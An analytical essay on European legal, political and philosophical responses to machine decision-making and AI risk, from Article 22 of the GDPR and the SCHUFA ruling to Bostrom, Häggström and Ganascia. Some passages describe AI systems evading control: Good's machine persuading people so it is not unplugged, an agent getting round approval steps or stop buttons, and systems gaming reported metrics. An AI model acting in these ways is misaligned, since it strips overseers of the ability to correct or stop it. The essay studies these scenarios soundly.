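In February 2017 the European Parliament, in *Règles de droit civil sur la robotique*, asked the European Commission for civil-law rules on robots. In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, published a statement on artificial intelligence, robotics and "autonomous" systems. The group put "autonomous" in quotation marks because, like the German assessors of 2001, it held that only people can be autonomous in the moral sense. It concluded that people must keep meaningful control of machines and remain responsible for them, and it listed nine principles, from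 human dignity to sustainability.

This definition settles how people should use the word "autonomy" and gives a reason not to blame machines for human decisions. But a machine without moral autonomy can still act when nobody is controlling it, so the meaningful control the group demands also requires engineering and law.

### Fifteen citizens or 26,751

Denmark also had a way of asking citizens for a considered judgement. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, held its first consensus conference in 1987, on genetic engineering. The procedure has five steps:

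1. The Board invites people to apply and selects about fifteen who differ in age, education and occupation and have no special knowledge of the subject.

2. Over two weekends the panel studies the subject, writes its own questions and helps to choose the experts who will answer them.

3. At a public conference lasting several days, the experts answer and the panel cross-examines them.

4. The panel withdraws and writes a joint statement, which records any disagreements that remain.

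5. The panel reads its statement aloud. The experts may correct errors of fact but not the conclusions, and the Board sends the result to parliament.

After the 1987 conference, parliament left the genetic engineering of animals out of its first biotechnology research programme, as the panel had wanted. In 2007, the Council of Ethics held a debate open to anyone instead of using this procedure, so no group of citizens had to hear both sides and reach a conclusion.

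A panel shows what some ordinary people think, and why, once they know the subject, but not how many people in the country agree. The standard error of a share p in a random sample of n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). If 60 per cent of Danes favour something, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 people but 13 points for 15 people, so a panel of 15 could easily contain a majority against it.

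For TNS Opinion & Social's *Public Attitudes towards Robots* (2012), a Eurobarometer survey, interviewers visited 26,751 people aged 15 and over in the 27 countries of the European Union between 25 February and 11 March 2012. They asked whether people had a very positive, fairly positive, fairly negative or very negative view of robots. According to the European Commission (2012), 70 per cent had a positive view. Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012) reports that the figure was 88 per cent in Sweden and Denmark, while 44 per cent of Greeks had a negative view.

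The wording of the Eurobarometer surveys probably encouraged favourable answers about robots. Gnambs and Appel report in *Are robots becoming unpopular?* that interviewers first described a robot as "a machine which can assist humans in everyday tasks without constant guidance" and gave cleaning and rescue work as examples, so respondents were judging a helpful machine. The Commission department that ordered the survey also wanted to improve robots' image, and the survey report's introduction attributed some of the public's views to "misconceptions and fears".

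Most respondents had little basis for their opinions, since 87 per cent had never used a robot. Among those who had, 88 per cent viewed robots positively, compared with 68 per cent of the others. Using a robot may improve people's opinion of robots, but those who already like them are also more likely to buy one.

Respondents could also say where robots should be banned. Across the EU, 60 per cent chose the care of children, elderly people and disabled people, 34 per cent education, 27 per cent health care and 20 per cent leisure. Many of them were deciding about somebody else's care, and De Luca and Fortunati (2015), in *Robot shift from industrial production to social reproduction*, found pensioners supportive of robots in health care. In Britain, according to Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots?*, 61 per cent wanted to ban robots from care, while 64 per cent named military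 and security work as a priority for robots. The British answers are better explained by a wish for robots to take over dangerous work and leave human relationships alone than by a fear of losing control of machines, which would make military use an unlikely priority.

Opinion then became less favourable. On a scale from 0 to 9, Gnambs and Appel found that the average view of robots fell from 6.20 in 2012 to 5.79 in 2017. Comfort with a robot's help at work fell from 5.09 to 4.17, with nearly all of the drop after 2014. They suggest that people give more weight to a technology's drawbacks as it comes closer. The figures are also consistent with a growing fear of unemployment, and the survey data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

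### A more capable machine

The Danish Council came closest to the rationalists' question when it described the views of Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics who had experimented with implants in his own body. Warwick thought people would have to merge with artificial intelligence to stop machines from taking power. The Council reported this claim in one sentence without assessing it, although the claim affects the choice between the two frameworks. If Warwick was right, a ban on enhancement would leave people defenceless against machines. He may well have been wrong, because a person whose implant does most of the thinking depends on the implant and its maker.

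The Council also noted that many researchers thought robots with consciousness and a will of their own were possible in principle, though not soon. It concentrated on robots that already existed or were close to being built. It said that a learning robot's freedom to choose between actions was not comparable to human freedom. This is true, but it does not limit what the robot might do.

CERNA deliberately excluded the question of what to do about machines that could outwit the people supervising them. To avoid confusion with science fiction, it considered only prospects that were plausible for robotics. Its members knew about the idea. Its president, Dauchet (2014), had referred readers of an article to Wikipedia's entry on the technological singularity, and Grinbaum and colleagues cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example of recent writing about catastrophe before turning to concerns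 "grounded in real applications". This was a reasonable limit for advice to people building robots in 2014, but it would have been more reassuring if another official body had taken up the question. CNIL and the European Group on Ethics wrote about people who hand decisions to machines, but neither worked out what to do about machines that could outwit their supervisors.

The Eurobarometer gives only a hint of what the public thought. Juretzki reports in *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics* that 89 per cent agreed in the 2014 survey that robots need careful management, down two points from 2012, but people could have agreed because they were worried about jobs or about extinction. A British survey in 2016 included a more direct question. Robohub's *New survey on public attitudes towards robots* reports that 36 per cent saw artificial intelligence as a threat to humanity's long-term survival.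 Their answers suggest that enough people would have joined a public debate on the subject, though they are not evidence that the threat is real.

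## Legal limits on machine decisions

French law had restricted machine decisions for almost forty years by 2017, when CNIL asked everyone who uses an algorithm to stay vigilant. The restriction grew out of a wider concern about computerised files. Sweden's Data Act of 1973, the first national data protection law, required a licence for such files but had no general rule about the decisions an office could make with them.

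France went further after a scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to link its files on every citizen through a single identifying number. In *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, Djeffal (2020) traces the resulting rule from the French law of 6 January 1978 into European law.

### One word in the French law

The final text is in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). Article 2 covers decisions that involve a judgement of human behaviour. Courts may not base these decisions on an automated profile of someone's personality, and public offices and private firms may not use such a profile as their sole basis.

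Because of that one word, a bank may use a program's rating of a customer as unreliable if it also considers something else, but a French judge may not rely on a program's rating of a defendant as likely to reoffend, even alongside other evidence. The article does not cover a fine based on a measured speed, because a speed is not a personality profile.

Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning in any automated processing used against them. The law also created CNIL, which could order the destruction of data carriers in exceptional circumstances. If CNIL objected to a planned state file, the government could go ahead only with the agreement of the Council of State, the highest administrative court. CNIL's *1er rapport annuel 1978-1980* describes a study visit to Sweden.

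The legislators were mostly thinking about the future. According to Djeffal, they had heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". They conceded that human decisions are fallible too, so their argument did not depend on people being more accurate than machines. They worried that officials would use a machine to avoid responsibility, whereas Dubarle had imagined a machine of government that outplayed its citizens.

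### From Paris to Brussels

Few other countries copied the rule until the European Community took it up. The European Commission's first proposal, in 1990, contained no exceptions, but the European Parliament added some. In 1992 the Commission explained that the output of sophisticated software, "and even expert systems", looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight.

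This worry is reasonable, but the rule that followed was narrower. Article 15 of the 1995 data protection directive, which *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) describes as a qualified right, covered only decisions based solely on automated processing. An official who always defers to the computer still formally takes part in the decision, so the rule could miss the case the Commission had described.

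Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, kept the word "solely". It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a firm relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. The Commission had rejected consent as an exception in the 1990s, with some reason, since a person who needs a loan will usually agree to whatever the form requires.

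France kept its stricter rule for courts. In April 2018, Forteza's *Amendement no CL104* repeated the two-level structure of 1978 almost word for word. But public offices gained more freedom. Individual administrative decisions are now generally exempt from the ban, provided that the office gives people additional information (activeMind.legal, *Automated decision-making under French data protection law*). That June, the French Constitutional Council limited the exemption by ruling that an office may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the office's control and approval. For learning machines, this test is more useful than checking whether a person signed the decision.

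### When a score is a decision

European data protection authorities said in guidelines that a token sign-off is not enough to count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court applied this idea to Uber, whose software had flagged drivers for fraud. The court found that the staff who handled the resulting dismissals had made little more than a symbolic contribution.

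The main judgment came in December of that year, when the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that it was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. According to the judgment, a lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what it held about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

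The Court applied the three conditions of Article 22 to the score:

1. There must be a decision. The Court gave the word a broad meaning, which includes the calculation of a probability that someone will repay.

2. It must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's computers calculated the score from personal data, so it did.

3. It must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and this was enough.

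The CJEU avoided the question of what the bank's employee had done, because it treated the earlier scoring, which involved no employee, as the decision. The court reasoned that if only the bank made a decision, there would be a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know the formula.

If 1,000 applicants score below a bank's threshold, and an employee opens every file but refuses 980 of them, then under the judgment the score itself counts as an automated decision, which is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. If another bank receives the same scores but also studies payslips and rent payments, and refuses only 400, the score is probably just one piece of evidence. The Court did not set a percentage that separates the two cases. This is awkward for the agency, because whether its score is lawful depends on what its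 customers do with it.

The Court did not decide whether OQ should win. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had been decisive in her case, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA had met its conditions.

A later judgment, in an Austrian case about a refused mobile phone contract, strengthened the right to an explanation. Rödl & Partner's *France* reports that a complex formula does not count as an explanation, and that trade secrecy may not make the right ineffective. In October 2024 a group of French organisations, including Amnesty International (2024), asked the Council of State to stop the family benefits agency from scoring claimants to choose whom to investigate, arguing in part that the scoring breaches Article 22. An investigator still visits the claimant, so the dispute is partly about whether selecting someone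 for investigation is itself a decision.

### Changes to the rule

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new text would list the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a person's right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, so a bank would not have to use staff just because they could do the job. People would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. The change requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

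Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and recruitment software, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, reject its output and stop it. For some systems that identify people from a distance, two people must separately confirm a match. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

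Article 14 improves on Article 22, which mainly requires a firm to show that a person took part, because it concerns the quality of the oversight. But a maker can only make oversight possible. Whether the person at the screen has time for it depends on the employer, and another article requires the employer to assign the task to somebody competent.

### What reviewers change

Some of the clearest figures on how reviewers behave come from Poland. From 2014 its job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. The Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, which studied the system, suggested that the clerks lacked time, feared having to justify themselves to their superiors or thought the computer objective.

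Careful reviewers would make few changes if the program were accurate, so a low rate of changes does not prove blind trust. But if the Polish program put 5 per cent of people in the wrong group, the clerks caught fewer than one mistake in eight, even if every change they made was correct. For their record to look good, the program would have had to be right more than 99 times in 100, which is hard to believe of a questionnaire about people's job prospects.

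Human reviewers can catch some of a program's errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a program scored each call for risk. A technical fault had made it display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault and needed a supervisor's approval to override some scores. They had heard the caller's story and could look up the family's records, which gave them grounds to doubt a score.

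These cases suggest that a reviewer needs independent information as well as authority. Without it, a clerk can only compare the machine's answer with a vague impression. Clerks also have an incentive to follow the program, because they can blame it for a wrong recommendation but not for their own mistake in overriding a right one. The law sometimes adds to this pressure. Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues (2008), in *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe*, mention American rulings from 1975 and 1981 under which a pilot who fails to use the autopilot in a crisis may be negligent.

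### Liability for expert systems

A ban on machine decisions leaves open who pays when a permitted machine causes harm. The Karlsruhe researchers who had interviewed the developers of expert systems published a legal study of this question, *Rechtsprobleme von Expertensystemen* (Goebel, Scheller and Schmalz, 1992). The three lawyers found no relevant judgments in the largest German legal database, so they had to reason from general principles.

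Goebel and colleagues expected the responsibility of users to grow. A doctor who relies on a system must understand what it can do and interpret its results accordingly. If such a system became part of accepted medical practice, the doctor might even have a duty to consult it. If it contradicted the doctor's own diagnosis, they thought a court would either back a conscientious doctor or require a second opinion. They regarded both as evasions of the real question, which is whether the doctor's method or the machine's is better.

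They then considered a patient who suffers harm although the doctor has made no mistake in using the system:

1. The patient has no claim against the doctor, who has done everything the contract required.

2. The patient has no contract with the developer.

3. Liability for defective products probably doesn't help. German law applied it to movable things, and it was doubtful whether an expert system was one. The patient would also have to prove a defect in a program that deals in uncertain knowledge, where experts themselves disagree.

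4. Finding the person at fault is hardly possible either. An expert, a knowledge engineer and a programmer build the system together, and their contributions merge as the work proceeds. Correct rules and a correct inference engine can still produce a wrong answer in combination.

The patient would therefore bear the loss. Goebel and colleagues proposed three remedies: an approval procedure, new liability rules, or a common insurance fund that everyone from the expert to the user pays into and that pays out regardless of fault. The fund is the most practical, because it pays the patient without anyone having to work out who did what. They also saw its weakness, which is that insurers can't price a risk they have no figures on.

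A European directive of 2024 has since dealt with part of the problem by counting software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a program is too complex for a claimant to prove a defect, but a defect is likely, a court can presume one. The directive covers injuries and damaged property, but it doesn't compensate people who are refused a loan because of a faulty program.

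### The responsibility gap

The lawyers' difficulty was that too many people had contributed to a system. Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that with learning machines there may be nobody to find:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it, which means that they know enough to predict its behaviour and can influence it.

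2. With an ordinary machine, somebody does. The manufacturer specifies how it will behave. If it departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible, and otherwise the operator is.

3. A learning machine changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory. In a neural network, the result of learning is a mass of numbers that nobody can read as rules. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes in order to improve, so its mistakes are not defects.

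4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or prevent a particular action, so it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

5. Society must therefore either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

The fourth step is weak because people can control a risk without controlling each event. Suppose a firm sells 100,000 learning robots, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring somebody. It can't predict which robots will do so, but it knows to expect about ten injuries and chooses to sell the robots anyway. Nagenborg and colleagues compared robots with dogs, whose keepers are responsible for accidents they did not foresee. They proposed that a robot's keeper should have to prove his innocence, for example by showing that he had followed the instructions. If he did so, the manufacturer would be responsible. Each robot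 could carry a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, for an independent body to examine.

Part of Matthias's argument still holds. If the robots injure far fewer people than the human workers they replace, selling them may be the right decision. In that case nobody deserves blame for the ten injuries, even if the firm compensates the victims. The responsibility gap is more serious when nobody could estimate the risk in advance, because the firm then did not knowingly accept any number of injuries.

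### Electronic persons

In its resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament considered another way to fill the gap. It held that, for the time being, a human and not a robot must be responsible, and it asked the Commission to examine compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots. It suggested that in the long run the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" who would have to make good any damage they cause.

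More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to legal personhood for robots in an open letter in 2018. They thought its supporters overrated existing robots and were too influenced by science fiction. They also found no suitable legal model for it. If robots had the status of natural persons, they could claim human rights. The legal personhood of companies was not a suitable model either, because human beings stand behind a company and direct it.

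A practical objection is that manufacturers could use a robot's legal personhood to avoid liability. Suppose a firm registers a robot as a person and gives it €10,000, and the robot then causes an injury worth €500,000. If only the robot is liable, the victim recovers 2 per cent of the damage and the firm loses nothing more. Limited companies cause the same problem, but legislators accept it to encourage investment. Compulsory insurance would protect the victim, but it could cover the robot's owner just as well, without making the robot a person. In 2020 the European Parliament itself stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

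### One agent, many systems

The 1978 rule fits a machine that produces one result about one person for one office. An AI agent that works across thousands of computer systems may write code, rent servers, move money and send messages, and few of these actions are decisions about a person under Article 22. The article also binds whoever controls the processing, not the machine, so there may be nobody to sue if an agent's operator is unknown or abroad.

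Scale makes the demand for a human reviewer harder to meet. If an agent takes 100,000 significant decisions a day and each takes five minutes to review properly, one person can review 96 in an eight-hour day, and the operator needs more than 1,000 reviewers. Eleven reviewers could check about 1 per cent of the decisions, which is enough to find a repeated mistake. If 500 decisions contain the same error, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or over 99 per cent. But a single disastrous action has a 99 per cent chance of escaping review, and even if it is reviewed, it may already be irreversible.

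The operator could instead require approval before certain kinds of action, such as large payments or changes to the agent's own permissions. This works only if the approval step is engineered so that the agent can't get round it. A stop button has a similar limit, because it stops only the copies of the agent that the operator can reach.

The stricter half of the French law works better at scale. When a legislature bans machine profiles from sentencing, nobody has to review thousands of them, and an inspector only has to check whether a court used one. A similar ban could cover other powers that people never want to delegate, such as launching a nuclear weapon. But a ban means giving up whatever the machine would have done better, and competing states may be unwilling to do that.

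## The continental and rationalist framings compared

Writers on machine decisions have long worried about competition between states. In 1966 the British writer C. Maxwell Cade argued that a country led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would dominate the others, so every major nation would have to hand power to "mechanical ministers" or submit to one that had. In the same year Alfvén published his novel, in which a computer replaces the ministers. Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe includes Cade's argument but omits Alfvén's novel, which had been available in English since 1968.

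### Two separate literatures

The timeline has 13 dated entries, from Samuel Butler's 1863 essay on machines as humanity's successors to Vinge's 1993 argument that nobody could keep a superintelligence locked up. Only one is from continental Europe, the Czech play *R.U.R.* (1921) by Karel Čapek, in which robots kill every human except one. Several other authors on the list, such as John von Neumann, were born on the continent but wrote in English in North America. I. J. Good has three entries.

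Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, called his timeline incomplete and restricted it to catastrophic risk, which is a fair reason to omit work such as that at the Örebro repair shop. But the timeline also omits Wiener, an American who warned in 1950 about machines that follow their instructions too literally, so nationality doesn't fully explain the gaps. When a reader doubted that the timeline had been worth the effort, Muehlhauser replied that there had been a remote chance of finding a good idea new to him, but he had found none. Everything on the timeline except Čapek's play was in English.

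Burden's 2023 history, written with Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, names no German, French or Nordic forerunner. It goes from Turing and Good through Vinge and Kurzweil to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and leaves out even Čapek. It shows the field widening after 2014, when social and political scientists joined and some researchers began to describe disasters that don't involve a single dominant machine. Those researchers seem to have reached these ideas without reading Ellul or Schelsky.

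The older continental writers could not have engaged with the rationalists in return. Günther Anders died in 1992, Jonas in 1993, Ellul in 1994 and Luhmann in 1998, all before Yudkowsky founded his institute. The ethics councils and parliamentary offices of the 2010s had the chance to respond but mostly chose not to.

### Why they did not meet

Nobody has properly studied the reasons, so any explanation is partly guesswork for now. In a second funding proposal on Manifund, Johan Fredrikzon, the historian who wanted to republish Alfvén's novel, writes that scholars still can't explain how AI came to be seen as an existential risk. He asked for $5,000 to spend a month planning a history of the idea. His three case studies would cover 1870 to 1970, 1989 to 2004 and 2005 to 2025, which leaves out the years of the Nordic union projects and most of the expert-system boom.

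Language only partly explains why people in Oxford didn't read the continental work. It can explain why they didn't read the Bundestag's report on expert systems, since hardly anyone translates parliamentary reports. English readers also had to wait until 2022 for Dupuy's book on catastrophe and until 2025 for Anders's. But language can't explain why people in Oxford didn't read Ellul, whose best-known book came out in English in 1964. Jonas's followed in 1984, and Wiener had translated Dubarle's main passage in 1950.

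The two groups also worked in very different institutions. A technology assessor answers a client's question about a machine that is about to arrive, delivers the report and moves on to the next subject, whereas the rationalists had no client. Muehlhauser reports that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others first discussed many of their ideas on the extropians' mailing list, which a group of technological optimists started in 1991. Its members had agreed to keep the discussions from before 1998 private, so a sociologist in Bielefeld could not have read them.

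Funding probably does more to separate the two literatures now than it did then. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, point out that the American foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to research on AI safety. Researchers who depend on such grants have little reason to write about works councils, just as those who depend on a German ministry have little reason to write about superintelligence. But Burden dates the growth in funding to the years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, when the two literatures were already separate.

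As an explanation, distrust of forecasts fits the 2010s best, when official bodies in Europe had heard of superintelligence but declined to discuss it. Assessors who remembered the disappointment of expert systems had good reason to be wary of another grand prediction. But Jonas and Dupuy wanted people to take the worst forecasts more seriously, so distrust doesn't explain the whole tradition. The difference in institutions probably mattered most, because neither group needed to read the other's work to do its own.

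### Three who crossed over

Bostrom left Sweden and joined the rationalist tradition. He took his first degree in Gothenburg and his doctorate in London, and he wrote his main works in English at Oxford. He could have read Alfvén in Swedish, but his argument draws far more on Good and decision theory than on any Swedish work.

Olle Häggström stayed in Gothenburg, where he is a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he describes himself as mostly on the safety side, meaning those concerned with existential risk. He defends the goal-centred argument against the common objection that a program which only produces text can't hurt anyone until robots improve. He answers that such a program could persuade people to act for it, so persuasion is the skill to watch.

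A year later, Häggström (2025) took up Jonas's question of what one person may stake on behalf of everybody else. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, he imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge as it opens, which would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Most passengers would refuse. He argues that AI companies are taking the same kind of gamble with eight billion people, without asking them.

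The American computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and puts his own at 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each product separately, because small risks add up. If every new model carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them. This accumulation of risk is also the best reason for Jonas's rule. Häggström thinks the present risk is in double digits. He doesn't derive that estimate, but he also argues that developers should have to prove the risk is small before they release a model.

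He is less like Jonas on politics. He concedes that giving every individual a veto would stop all large engineering projects, so he asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know something about it. He also calls longtermism, the doctrine that the far future should dominate our decisions, an "impractical detour". If a machine might kill everyone now alive, there is no need to count the people who might live in a million years. This removes the astronomical numbers from the rationalist argument, and therefore also the step that Thorstad attacked.

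Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher of mind at Mainz, worked in both communities. In 2015 he and several members of the German-speaking effective altruism movement, which overlaps with the rationalists, published a paper on the risks of AI, including superintelligence. From 2018 he sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, where he helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. In a 2019 newspaper article he complained that industry representatives had got the phrase removed and that the group's guidelines ignored long-term risks.

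In 2017 Metzinger also described a scenario that fits neither framing well, offering it as a thought experiment rather than a forecast. In it, a superintelligence is benevolent and understands ethics better than people do. It finds that human lives contain more suffering than joy, and that people fail to notice this because evolution gave them a strong bias towards staying alive. It therefore concludes, out of kindness, that humanity should come to a gentle end. The scenario is a problem for critics of Bostrom who hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover moral truth, because that truth might not favour human survival.

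### Ganascia against the singularity

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist who chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, made the most sustained French attack on the rationalist account. His book *Le Mythe de la Singularité* ("The Myth of the Singularity") appeared in February 2017, a month before the parliamentary report that dismissed the singularity as speculation.

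Ganascia's technical case began with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He argued that a past trend isn't guaranteed to continue, that silicon has physical limits, and that faster chips don't amount to intelligence in any case. He added that learning machines work towards goals set by people and can't give themselves new ones. He thought the singularity had less in common with science than with ancient gnostic religion, which promised escape from a flawed world through secret knowledge.

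He was right that chips would become harder to improve, but companies responded by buying many more of them. Burden reproduces estimates that the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, and about every ten months after 2015. Over a decade, computing power would grow 32-fold at the first rate and more than 4,000-fold at the second.

The argument about ends does not apply to Bostrom's machine, which never chooses its final goal. Somebody gives it the goal of making paperclips, and it seeks power only as a means to that goal. Grba (2025) makes the same mistake in *Insidious Imaginaries* when he doubts that software could adopt domination as its ultimate purpose.

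Ganascia's political argument was stronger. He compared the technology companies to firefighters who start fires, since they warned the public about AI while building it. He thought stories about a distant singularity distracted people from companies that were already taking over work that states used to do, such as verifying people's identity. This is a good reason to look hard at who is issuing a warning, but the danger could be real whatever their motives.

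### Four questions

The table compares the typical forms of the two framings, and some writers don't fit them. Günther and Steinbuch were mainly interested in what machines could become, and many people in the rationalist tradition now describe gradual disasters.

| Question | Continental framing | Rationalist framing |
|---|---|---|
| What gets out of control? | An arrangement of people, organisations and machines | One very capable agent with the wrong goal |
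| How? | Through many small decisions, each of which makes sense to somebody | The agent finds means that its makers did not intend, perhaps after rapidly improving itself |
| How should people treat uncertainty? | Rule out certain gambles, ask who bears the risk, or wait for evidence | Estimate the probability and multiply it by the size of the loss |
| What should people do? | Use laws, bargaining, public assessment and refusal | Give the machine safe goals before it becomes powerful, or slow down until that is possible |

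The two framings disagree less than they seem to about what gets out of control. In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Bostrom's institute, proposed that advanced AI would consist of many separate services, each with a bounded task and limited resources. A theorist of distributed agency would have found this picture familiar. Burden reports two replies to it. The first is that many complicated tasks don't divide neatly into parts. The second is that a single general agent would probably do better in the market than a collection of services, so companies would eventually build one. If the second reply is correct, the rationalists' agent is a product of commercial competition, the cause many continental writers had long feared.

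The accounts of how control is lost have also moved closer together. In Paul Christiano's 2019 scenario, which Burden summarises, police forces and companies use systems trained to reduce reported crime or raise reported satisfaction. The reported figures improve while actual conditions get worse, and there is no particular day on which it becomes too late. Ellul's hospital went wrong in the same way because it counted patients per surgeon.

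The two framings still differ on why people can't undo the damage. In Alfvén's novel, people could pull the plug, but they would starve. In a 1970 article quoted by Muehlhauser, Good imagined a machine that uses persuasion to avoid being unplugged. It recommends who should operate it, sees that they are well paid, picks older men who don't fear losing their jobs, and later replaces them with robots. Alfvén's problem calls for reserves and manual skills, but these would help little against Good's machine, because it influences the people who have them.

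The philosopher Ben Garfinkel, whose criticism Burden also reports, objected to predicting what people will build from what most possible designs would do. An airliner with 100 windows that open has 2<sup>100</sup> combinations of open and closed windows, and all the windows are closed in only one of them. Airliners still fly with all their windows closed because engineers choose that combination. In the same way, most conceivable superintelligences might seize resources while the ones people build do not. That depends on whether companies notice bad behaviour early and correct it, so the rationalists' question about goals leads back to the assessors' question about who tests the machine and who can reject it.

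The two framings differ most on uncertainty. Loi and colleagues accuse longtermists of false precision. They argue that the chance of human-level AI by some date is only an average of opinions, and that multiplying it by trillions of future lives makes every present injustice look trivial. Those opinions have been unstable. Häggström notes that the best-known estimate of 2020 put the decisive breakthrough about three decades away, and that by 2024 many experts were talking about less than ten years. These figures were never measurements, but the revision made the danger more urgent, so people who ignored the early estimates because they were uncertain had less time than they thought.

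People who refuse to use numbers still make judgements about probability. A minister who spends nothing on a danger has in effect treated its probability as close to zero. Loi and colleagues themselves suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, that this could ruin international cooperation, and that humanity might then be unable to deal with threats to its existence. They call this path about as plausible as a catastrophe caused by a machine with the wrong goals. The path has three steps, and if each had a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end would be 12.5 per cent. Nobody knows whether 50 per cent is right, but anyone who calls two dangers about equally plausible has already made a rough estimate.

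European critics also object that rationalists treat superintelligence as inevitable instead of asking whether people want it. This is a fair complaint about some company directors, but it is an odd one for Europeans to make about Americans, because the French thinker Jacques Ellul argued that technological development is inevitable at greater length than almost anyone.

Each side's remedy rests on an assumption that the other has examined. Rationalists who want to give a machine the right goals have to say whose goals those are, and Nygaard's metalworkers understood why an owner and a mechanic might answer differently. A union that negotiates over a system assumes that the system will stay within the agreement. This was a safe assumption for a planning program in 1975, but rationalists question whether it holds for more autonomous machines.

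### Eighty-one papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who work in Karlsruhe and Fribourg, used the methods of technology assessment to find out what authors in the rationalist literature take for granted when they describe an AI that nobody can control.

On 27 September 2024 the three researchers searched two large databases of academic publications, Scopus and Web of Science, for terms such as "existential risk" together with "artificial intelligence". They found 233 items and removed 45 duplicates. They kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts, and 81 after reading the papers themselves. At least two of the researchers read each paper and recorded how it defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and which material, economic and political conditions it discussed.

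Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the papers discussed the conditions a future AI depends on, which include chips, electricity, data centres, investors and a government that allows it. The papers typically presented AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply grow. Among the few exceptions, Thorstad wrote about physical and economic bottlenecks, and Leggett argued that the market is already a machine out of control, with the single goal of a return on capital.

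Bareis and colleagues also object to the calculations in the collection. One paper put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 0.05 per cent if developers build on language models. Another proposed 5 per cent as a limit on acceptable risk. They argue that such figures give authors the standing of experts and make guesses look like findings. They end with a list of questions for readers to ask of any such paper, including who owns the technology in the story and what its authors stand to gain from attention.

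The review's questions are useful, and its main finding is probably right about the papers it covers. But the selection limits what the finding proves. The review included only English-language work in indexed academic publications, while conceding that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. This excluded *Superintelligence* and Christiano's scenario. The argument about gradual disempowerment, which is largely about economic and political conditions, came out four months after the search. The review also acknowledges that critical authors seem to publish elsewhere. It describes most of its results in phrases such as "almost no" and "a considerable proportion", so a reader can't tell whether a fault occurs in twenty papers or sixty.

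Bareis and colleagues go further than their finding allows when they conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. A paper's failure to mention electricity doesn't show that electricity will run short. To show that the danger is implausible, they would have to name a condition that is likely to fail. They also give much weight to writers who expect machines to become conscious, though the goal-centred argument doesn't require machines to experience their goals consciously.

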